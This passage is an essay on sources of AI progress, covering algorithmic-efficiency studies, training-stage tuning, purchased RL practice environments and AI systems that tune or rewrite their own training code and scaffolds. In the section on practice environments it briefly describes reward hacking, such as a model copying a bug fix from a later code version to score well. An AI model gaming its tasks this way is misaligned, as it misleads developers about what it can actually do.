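Most of the components made little difference. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network from growing too large or too small. A newer method of updating the parameters saved a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of representing word order saved 1.44. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how big the updates are at each stage of training, made less than a 5 percent difference.

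The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern design with a standard one from before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains together predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but the actual improvement at this scale was only 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Because of this coupling problem, someone who tested the parts this way would overrate each modern part.

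To explain the gap between 7.9 and 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes and found that one innovation, the Transformer, became more valuable as the amount of computation grew. Google researchers introduced this design in 2017, and almost all of today's language models use it. The older design, called an LSTM, reads text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can compare each word directly with the earlier ones. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. If the trend continues, the advantage would be about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017 and several hundred-fold at those of 2023.

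A second innovation was a better way to divide additional computation between larger models and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to use most of it for larger models. With 100 times as much computation, a developer who followed their formula would use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 10 times each in this case. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much this correction helped, assuming that developers had followed the earlier advice.

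Efficiency gains multiply, so it is easier to compare them by counting doublings:

| Source of the gain, at 2023 computing budgets | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 8.5 |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| All the smaller changes together | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Unexplained | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Total (rounded) | 22,000 | 14.4 |

Two ideas therefore account for 88 percent of the doublings that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, and for about 72 percent of all 14.4 doublings. This progress is much lumpier than Hanson's citation data would suggest. The result also contradicts his experience that one reasonable architecture is about as good as another.

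But the large gains appear only at large scale. For a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, all the algorithmic progress of the period might amount to a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that a decade of hardware improvement would bring. The Transformer became more valuable as developers bought more chips. The apparent steady flow of new ideas may therefore be one idea applied with more and more computation. Researchers with small budgets could also overlook an important idea, because its benefits would barely show in their experiments.

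### Replies and newer estimates

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* takes the result seriously but objects to how far it is extrapolated. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, but the conclusions are about budgets roughly 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the gap between the two designs' rates of improvement by 25 percent in either direction. With performance at 10¹⁶ operations held at the measured value, their explained total, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large innovations provided most of the gain in every case, so their ranking is more reliable than the estimated size of the gain.

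Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, argues that the study by Gundlach and colleagues may even understate the importance of large ideas. The study counted the mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, as a twofold gain at any scale. Two other studies estimated gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, and in both the advantage grew with the amount of computation. Using an earlier version of the figures, Forethought also estimates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, compared with every 7 months as runs actually grew. Nearly all of that slower progress would still have come from the Transformer.

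Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, point to training data as a different source of progress. They took a typical published model design and a typical public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using various combinations of the two. The newer designs improved efficiency 3.7-fold, and the newer text improved it 12-fold. The 2019 collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, developers were using pages from the whole web and training a separate program to predict which ones would improve a model.

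This suggests that many small ideas drove progress after GPT-2, since better data comes from a lot of separate work on collecting, cleaning and filtering. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest innovation in Gundlach and colleagues' account. The two studies are compatible if a large change of architecture came first and many improvements to the data followed. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from messier text.

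### The trillion-dollar task

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett gave an example of how progress could be lumpy in its effects. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task, such as translating documents, driving cars or stacking boxes. Companies would automate the most profitable task first, then the next most profitable, and so on. If they spent $1 trillion a year, they would automate one task a year, and 1,000 tasks would take 1,000 years.

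Now suppose a general system costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion and takes the whole first year. But in the second year the same money pays for 1,000 more tasks. Barnett called this one big lump, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

The result depends heavily on how the cost is split between the general system and the individual tasks. If the general system cost $500 billion and each task another $500 billion, the second year would bring two more tasks instead of 1,000. Barnett also pointed out that generality comes in degrees. GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2, so useful abilities arrive before the system is complete. He guessed that going from a system that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate nearly all would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times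 as much training computation.

A concentrated cost also doesn't imply a single large idea. The $999 billion might pay for one large design advance or for ten thousand small improvements, and the second year would look the same either way. So even if Hanson is right about how people develop AI, he could be wrong about how suddenly it spreads through the economy.

### Scoring the debate

Also in 2023, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong searched the 700-page book of the debate for predictions that later events had tested. The contributor concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better than Yudkowsky, though the result could be anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson, depending on which topics mattered most. Hanson did best on computing power, which turned out to be far more important than Yudkowsky had expected.

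Many commenters disagreed, partly because they interpreted the two men's predictions differently. One recalled Hanson's admiration for Cyc and thought his view implied that deep learning would fail. Others disputed the point about computing power. One of them imagined sending either modern chips or the Transformer paper back to 2008, and thought researchers would have made quick progress with the paper alone.

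The reviewer thought it was hard to say who had won the argument over large and small ideas. One participant sided with Hanson because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. Another replied that the main difference was more computation, plus the engineering needed to use it. This commenter argued that the first system to reach a new level is often full of improvised fixes that later versions turn out not to need. The commenter expected someone to match GPT-4 within two or three years using simple code and at most two new ideas.

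### One idea, a great deal of work

Both commenters could be right, because the number of ideas behind a technology is separate from how much detailed work each idea needs before it becomes useful. Container shipping began with the simple idea of treating the box, rather than the goods inside, as the unit of transport. But ports had to install new cranes, and countries had to agree on standard sizes. Trade benefited a little more each time another port joined.

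A reader of Hanson's post about citations noted that the many small improvements made while developing the atomic bomb didn't increase its power at first. Its power stayed at zero until everything worked together, then jumped to the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT. Someone who measured only explosive power would have seen years of small steps as one enormous leap.

The Transformer was more like the container. Its advantage grew gradually, and only because developers learned to train larger models. As networks got bigger, training often became unstable or ran out of memory. Patel and Han think research on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of computation usable at all. Gundlach and colleagues likewise say some changes with little effect on efficiency made training much more reliable. The 352-fold gain therefore includes the benefit of a lot of detailed work, even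 though the table lists it under one idea. This evidence favors Yudkowsky's view on the number of ideas and Hanson's on the work they required.

Developing a large idea takes work, which gives competitors time to catch up. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3 three years later. Larger budgets also make large ideas easier to find independently. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly have missed it.

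If AI systems take over the detailed work, the delay between a large idea and its payoff could become much shorter. But an idea that pays off only at scale would still have to wait for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms increase ability only as far as the available training computation allows, so even a brilliant discovery would add little until its developer had enough chips to use it. Forethought also raises the opposite possibility, that each increase in computation may bring new ideas within reach. AI systems in a takeoff that begins with a very large stock of chips could then find many ideas that nobody has yet been able to test.

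## What still has to be tuned skill by skill in today's models

In a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra divided progress in language models into "scale" and "schlep". Scale means training larger models on more data with more computation, and using computation more efficiently. Schlep means the laborious, detailed work of making a model useful, such as writing better instructions for it, collecting examples of a particular task, connecting it to a search engine and adding checks for invented facts. Cotra thought scale had contributed by far the most to progress up to GPT-4.

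More scale improves almost every skill at once, and so does some schlep. Cotra's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user tells the model to reason step by step before answering. It helped with both mathematics and common sense, and it helped larger models more. But a collection of well-drafted merger contracts may help only with contracts. The slow-takeoff argument depends on there being a lot of work like collecting contracts, which developers have to repeat for each skill.

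### From raw text to a working agent

Most developers say little about how they tune their models, but NVIDIA has published many of its choices for Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open model for agent work. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the stages of its training. The model first learned to predict text (pretraining), then to handle long documents, and then trained on a narrower body of material about software engineering (mid-training). In later stages, it imitated examples of good work (supervised fine-tuning) and attempted tasks that a program scored (reinforcement learning). Users then run it inside a scaffold.

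Developers have something to adjust at every stage:

| | What developers adjust | How they test it | Does the setting carry over to larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | Shares of web text, code, mathematics and so on | Short training runs on rival mixtures | Partly, since large models cope better with messy text |
| Architecture and optimiser | Types of layer, number of experts, size of updates | Small models trained with and without a change | Update sizes often do, but the benefit of a new design can grow or shrink |
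| Mid-training and fine-tuning | Examples, their proportions, length of each stage | Further training, then tests of the finished model | Little public evidence |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, scoring rules, difficulty | Success rates and checks for cheating | Stronger models need harder tasks |
| Scaffold | Tools, instructions, memory | The same model in different scaffolds | Often not, since better models need less help |

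*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a typical way of testing data mixtures. The developers of Steerling-8B, a model designed to be easy to interpret, trained copies of the pretrained model on four candidate mixtures, using 10 billion tokens (word fragments) of each. Three mixtures improved the model substantially, but the fourth, code alone, did not. Only a broader mixture with added code improved the results on every benchmark, so the developers used it for the full run of 150 billion tokens. The four trials together used about a quarter as many tokens as that run.

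The shares in a training mixture have to add up to 100 percent, so raising some means lowering others. *ZGCM-1* (2026) documents an open model for mathematics and web search. Across three stages of mid-training, recordings of agents at work rose from 1.5 to 3.3 percent of the data, and general knowledge rose from 10.5 to 14.2 percent. Material repeated from pretraining, which keeps the model from forgetting what it learned earlier, fell from 13 to 9 percent.

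Data and architecture seem to depend on each other much less. In the experiments by Patel and Han, the sum of one effect for architecture and one for data explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. So at least in small models, one team can improve the data while another improves the architecture, and most of the gains will add up.

Nemotron 3.5 Super is a mixture-of-experts model that combines Transformer layers with Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text much as an LSTM does. Its developers also had to choose a learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model's weights. For mid-training, they raised it to 0.00001, about twice its value at the end of pretraining, and held it constant.

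Developers can often find such settings with little computation. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how to rescale a network so that the best learning rate stays about the same as the network grows. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning took 7 percent as much computation as pretraining the large model. New designs are harder to judge from small tests, because some, like the Transformer, show most of their benefit only at large scale.

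### Stages that depend on one another

Testing takes more compute when the effect of one training stage appears only after the next. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), which presents a mid-training recipe developed on Nemotron models, found that quick measurements of a base model, including how well it predicted text, didn't reliably predict its performance after fine-tuning. The researchers therefore gave every candidate the same fine-tuning and compared the results. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, this test took about 33 billion tokens of extra training. In Herbert Simon's example, a burglar could open a safe quickly because each dial clicked as soon as it was right, but the researchers got comparable feedback only after another round of training.

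The training stages can also work against one another. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, very long fine-tuning can reduce how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning. A team that kept fine-tuning until its scores peaked could therefore make the finished model worse. The chip designers had the same problem when they improved their own modules but made neighbouring ones worse.

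The choice of scaffold can hide the effect of this work. NVIDIA normally tests its models in OpenHands, a scaffold for coding agents, where the base model already scored well and mid-training changed little. But *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reports that mid-training makes models less sensitive to which scaffold they run in, which matters for an open model because its users run it in many different scaffolds.

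Some scaffolding work also becomes unnecessary. Chain-of-thought prompting started as an instruction users typed. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to reason step by step without being told to.

### How much computing goes into experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million, or a tenth, went into final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. Its researchers estimated the cost of each final run separately. For GPT-4.5, they assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour.

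Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before selling shares. Final runs took 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million in R&D compute spending and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's is higher, as would be expected if companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what works, but three companies are too few to settle whether this is so.

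The other 80 or 90 percent pays for synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models as well as tuning. The figures also measure money, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual calculations. An experiment that leads to a better optimiser also improves every skill at once. The estimates therefore show that finding out what works costs several times as much as the final runs, but not how much of that cost recurs for each skill.

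Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on research computing at about $9 billion for 2025, and Barber and Denain give a projection of around $19 billion for 2026. If final runs still took a tenth of the 2026 total, everything else would cost about $17 billion, though OpenAI hasn't said whether the share has changed.

### Practice tasks for sale

Reinforcement-learning environments are the clearest example of work on particular skills. For a study published by Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who make or use them. In one of their examples, the model works in a copy of Excel. It has to turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region, and a grading program compares its table with a correct one. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to successful attempts. An environment like this can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment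 often contains only one, such as fixing a bug.

SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies that build environments, and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of copied websites. Older suppliers of training data, such as Mercor and Surge, also sell environments, and AI laboratories increasingly build their own. Prices vary a lot:

| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
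| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a laboratory | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Computation for training on one task | About $2,400 |

The last figure comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, which assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. That costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if a laboratory reuses the task in five runs. Mechanize sells such tasks and uses the figure to argue that laboratories should pay for good ones, so it has a financial interest in the estimate.

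In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks. American companies also sell Chinese laboratories about $500 million worth of training data, including some environments, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier.

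Few laboratories disclose how many environments they use, but DeepSeek did in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025). It reported more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks, many of which it had generated automatically.

The environments themselves also need tuning. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up the fix in a later version of the same code. Builders close such loopholes over many rounds. Finding experts to write tasks was less of a problem than checking the experts' work.

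Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Training compares good attempts with bad ones, so a task teaches the model nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 percent of the time at the start, and one would discard a task once the success rate reached about 70 percent. As the model improves, it therefore runs out of useful tasks and needs harder ones. If this continues above the human level, people or AIs will still have to make new tasks during the takeoff.

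### Does practice at one skill improve others?

A million practice tasks would be an enormous burden if each taught a separate skill, but less of one if the skills overlapped. In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025), David Hugh-Jones expects little overlap. He argues that pretraining gave people a misleading impression of how AI learns. A model can learn from text about plumbing and text about insurance in the same way because both have the same format. But learning to *be* a plumber or an actuary requires practice, and the two kinds of practice have little in common. People spend years specialising, and he thinks AI will likewise have to master one field after another.

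In the 2025 paper *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields. To find out why, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using two methods. The model also improved in other fields when trained with reinforcement learning, but it often lost some of its general abilities when trained to imitate worked solutions. So the training method can determine whether a skill transfers, even when the subject is the same.

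In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues trained models using only reinforcement learning, with 92,000 examples from six fields. The models improved easily at mathematics, coding and science when trained on other fields, but they improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables only when trained on each directly. The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining having already covered the first three fields well. If so, training in one field can bring out abilities a model already has in another, but it can't easily supply missing ones.

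*MidTool* (2026) found limits to transfer at an earlier stage by changing only the mid-training data and keeping the fine-tuning fixed. It compared Dolmino, a general-purpose collection, with its own mixture of two kinds of synthetic material about using software tools. The model trained on Dolmino did fairly well on a test of calling software functions, but much worse on two tests that were closer to real agent work. On one of these, MCP-Universe, it did worse than with no mid-training at all. Training on the right skill also wasn't enough if the examples covered only part of it. Either half of the tool-use mixture alone left the model below the same baseline, although the complete mixture improved it substantially overall.

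Skills therefore seem to transfer often between familiar kinds of task but only weakly to unfamiliar ones. This leaves much less tuning to do than if every task needed its own, though still a considerable amount. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over to other abilities less well, and another wanted tasks to share common skills for this reason. The two studies from 2025 trained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show whether skills transfer more easily in the largest models.

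### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

Patel used to treat the market for practice tasks as evidence that human-level AI was still far off. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he argued that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, teaching them Excel in advance is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't close. People don't need a special training phase to rehearse every program they might use.

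Patel illustrated this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a standard problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the reply missed that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each small part of their job. The biologist will adapt, for example, if the next laboratory prepares its slides differently.

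Patel accepted that AI could learn to use common tools such as web browsers once and then share the skill with every copy, but he thought most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company or even one day. He also found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century.

In June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel compared the roughly 200 million tokens of language a person takes in by adulthood with the tens or hundreds of trillions a frontier model trains on. Larger models wouldn't close this gap. In the usual formula, one part of a model's error shrinks as the model grows and another as the data grows. An infinitely large model would remove only the first part, so it would still need about a tenth of the data to perform equally well.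 But Patel now thought that inefficient learning could still be worthwhile, because a developer can spread the cost of teaching a common task over billions of uses.

In November, Patel (2026) went further in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicting AI that matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Part of his evidence is that AI already speeds up work inside the leading laboratories. He was also struck by AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

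The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that AI was proving theorems without showing much ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel agreed, but thought this weakness mattered less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof is often only a means to that. AI laboratories mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and they can measure both. The persistence and wide reading that had brought AI so far in mathematics might therefore help even more in AI research.

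In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. He notes that GPT-6 can't do his video editing. But he no longer infers that these weaknesses will take long to fix. He now thinks that AI needs to become very good at only one field, AI research, and that the general learning methods it finds there will improve its other abilities. The Transformer's inventors built it for translation, and developers first worked out reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, yet both turned out to be useful almost everywhere.

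Cindy Wu objected that this leaves out the work of turning a vague goal into a measurement that a model can't cheat on, which she considers most of the work of building human-level AI. Patel replied that good general measurements exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters a new video game. Text prediction is easy to measure but can mislead. In NVIDIA's mid-training, it was one of the quick measures that failed to identify the best model for agent work.

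### Superb at mathematics, uneven at freelance work

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The best score in July 2025 had been about 5 percent. The same model scored only about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that figure, along with the leading score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent.

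Skill-by-skill tuning could explain the gap. Mathematics problems have definite answers, so developers can produce practice tasks easily and in bulk. A freelance project may involve a client's taste and several kinds of software, which makes good practice tasks much harder to build. ChinaTalk supports this explanation, attributing all the improvement between models that share a base, such as Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, to further training in particular fields.

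Or all skills may be improving together, with the improvement showing up later on some tests. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. An agent that makes a mistake on 17 percent of steps completes about 2.5 percent of projects. At just over 4 percent, it completes about 41 percent. A fourfold fall in mistakes produces a sixteenfold rise in completed projects, without any training specifically on freelance work. The same fourfold fall at an earlier stage, when the agent made more mistakes, could have barely changed the completion rate.

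OpenAI's data fit both readings, at different times. In November 2026 the company published the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how poorly they predict unseen text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. The base models have improved a great deal since GPT-5.3, though Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement. Even the earlier progress wasn't purely skill by skill, because learning to reason helped with many tasks.

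Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. GPT-6 Astra's two scores do show a chasm. But the Remote Labor Index is fairly open-ended, and the best score on it rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. So AI can improve quickly at open-ended work and still be far worse at it than at mathematics.

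The two readings differ most clearly over skills that nobody has trained for. If a new model is much better than the last one at an unfamiliar game or a newly invented programming language, the improvement is general. Public benchmarks rarely test this, because outsiders don't know what the laboratories trained their models on. The best evidence for general improvement is that, as Patel says, GPT-6 does nearly everything far better than GPT-3. But laboratories still buy thousands of practice tasks even though they have every reason to save money, which is the best evidence for skill-by-skill tuning.

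In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes considers all this work a substitute for the general learning algorithm that today's models lack. He thinks that with the right algorithm, neither people nor AI would need to do research to apply AI to each new job. Many economists, he says, expect people to do that research, and many AI researchers expect AI to do it. He guesses that an AI with that algorithm would need at most about 30 person-years of work to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence, and contrasts this with the millions that AI 2027 assumes for language models.

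## How far AI can now do the tuning itself

Tomasik's comparison with Microsoft Office assumes that people do the tuning. But where a program can score the result, AI systems already do much of this work by repeating four steps:

1. Propose a change to a component.
2. Run the changed system on a test.
3. Score the result.
4. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise go back to the old version.

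The searcher in Kauffman's NK model follows the same steps but changes parts at random, whereas a language model can read the code, draw on published research and look at why the last attempt failed before it proposes a change.

The loop suits a system with many parts if each part has its own clear score. In the earlier example, 10,000 components need 100 trials each. If a trial takes five minutes and each component has its own chip, the tuning takes a little over eight hours. At $3 per chip per hour, the million trials cost $250,000. A large number of parts is therefore no great obstacle in this favourable case, but real trials are often much slower and more expensive, and linked parts need testing together.

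### Before language models

Engineers automated parts of the tuning loop long before language models could write code. The simplest method was to try every combination on a grid of settings. In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed that choosing settings at random usually works better. With nine trials and two settings, a three-by-three grid tests only three values of each setting, while nine random trials test nine values of each. If only one of the settings matters much, random search tests three times as many values of it.

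Bayesian optimisation, which Jasper Snoek and colleagues applied to machine learning in the same year, also learns from earlier trials. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict how well untried settings would work. It then tries settings whose predicted results are good or uncertain.

Neural architecture search extended this approach to the design of the network itself. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to propose designs for others. The search tried 12,800 designs, using 800 chips at a time. In a follow-up, Google researchers used small images to search for a good building block, then stacked more copies of it to make a larger network for a harder task. The gains carried over, and the larger network was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best human-designed one.

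But people had chosen the list of layers and connections that the search could use. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that a form of random search did about as well as a leading architecture-search method on the same list, so much of the credit belonged to the people who wrote the list. The scaling method from *Tensor Programs V* lets engineers tune a small network and reuse its settings in a large one. This saves computation but doesn't produce anything new to tune.

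### Programs that rewrite programs

A language model can change anything it can write as code, so it doesn't need a list of options. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which keeps a population of programs and tries to produce better ones from them. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the new versions (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The selection also preserves variety, for example in the length and complexity of the programs (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). Variety helps with the dead ends of the NK model, since a program that isn't the best now may lead to a better one later.

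Alexander Novikov and colleagues at DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Google's Gemini. They worked on a kernel, a small routine that does a basic calculation on a chip. This one multiplies large tables of numbers. It divides each multiplication into blocks that fit the chip's memory, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the blocks. The researchers scored the rules on half of a set of real cases and kept the other half for a final check. The best rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent.

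These two numbers imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 percent, so a large speed-up requires improvements to many parts. The gain did carry over to a large model, shortening the training of Gemini itself. But a chip has a maximum speed, so gains on any one kernel must eventually level off. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said they took months to feed back into a better AlphaEvolve.

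The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewrites its own scaffold, the code around a fixed language model. It starts with a simple coding agent, which examines its failures on programming problems and edits its own code to do better. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to an archive if it still works. Any agent in the archive can become the parent of the next one.

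After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, up from 20 percent at the start. It had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started to generate several solutions and choose between them. The archive was essential. A version that always built on its latest agent made little progress, because bad changes left it with a worse starting point for the next round.

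The new scaffold also improved the results of language models other than the one it was developed with. The gains brought the agent roughly level with the best open hand-built scaffolds of the time, without any change to its language model. Newer language models have since brought much larger gains. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from scoring in the low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly solving it in two years.

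### Seven hundred experiments in two days

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a short program that lets a coding agent improve the training of a small language model. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes and scores it on how well it predicts unseen text. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and undoes it if the score gets worse. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour on one chip.

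Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. The improvements cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

So about 97 percent of the experiments failed, and each successful change saved about 0.6 percent on average. This is slow, unglamorous work of the kind Tomasik had in mind, but the agent did it instead of Karpathy. He had already tuned the program by hand and was surprised that the agent found so much. The gains carried over to a larger model, though one still tiny by commercial standards.

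An older tuning method might have done just as well. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, gave nine methods the same task, with 24 hours on one chip and three repeats each. Some methods could adjust only 14 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the updates. Others let a language model rewrite the code freely. These are some of the results, and lower scores are better:

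| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting point | – | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B alone | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B alone | Any of the code | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Any of the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a Bayesian method from 2011 | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a classical method | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

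Language models did badly when they could only choose numbers. They often picked settings that made the model being tuned too big for the chip's memory, which crashed the trial. Random search crashed in 56 percent of its trials and TPE in 11 percent. Two methods that used Qwen to predict good settings crashed in 48 and 61 percent, although Qwen was given the results of every earlier trial.

The best method combined a classical algorithm called CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES tracked which region of settings looked best and which settings needed to change together. In 30 percent of the trials, it passed this information to the language model, which nearly always replaced CMA-ES's suggested settings with its own. Even with a very small language model, this hybrid slightly outperformed all the purely classical methods.

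Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models work best as a complement to classical tuners. That seems right for a fixed list of settings, but the evidence is weaker for free editing of code, because the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and TPE was only 0.0002, about a tenth of the typical variation between repeats, and laboratories have since released much stronger models. None of the methods improved meaningfully after about 300 trials. All the trials used a model of around 50 million parameters, so the comparison doesn't test whether the winning settings would suit a larger one.

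### Research tasks at OpenAI

Karpathy's agent had one file to edit and one number to improve. Researchers at the leading laboratories give agents much more varied work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated how often agents succeed at this work without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

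Success also depended on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's own summary with others that iXBT (2026), a Russian technology site, and TechRadar, in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, took from the same report:

| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
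| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

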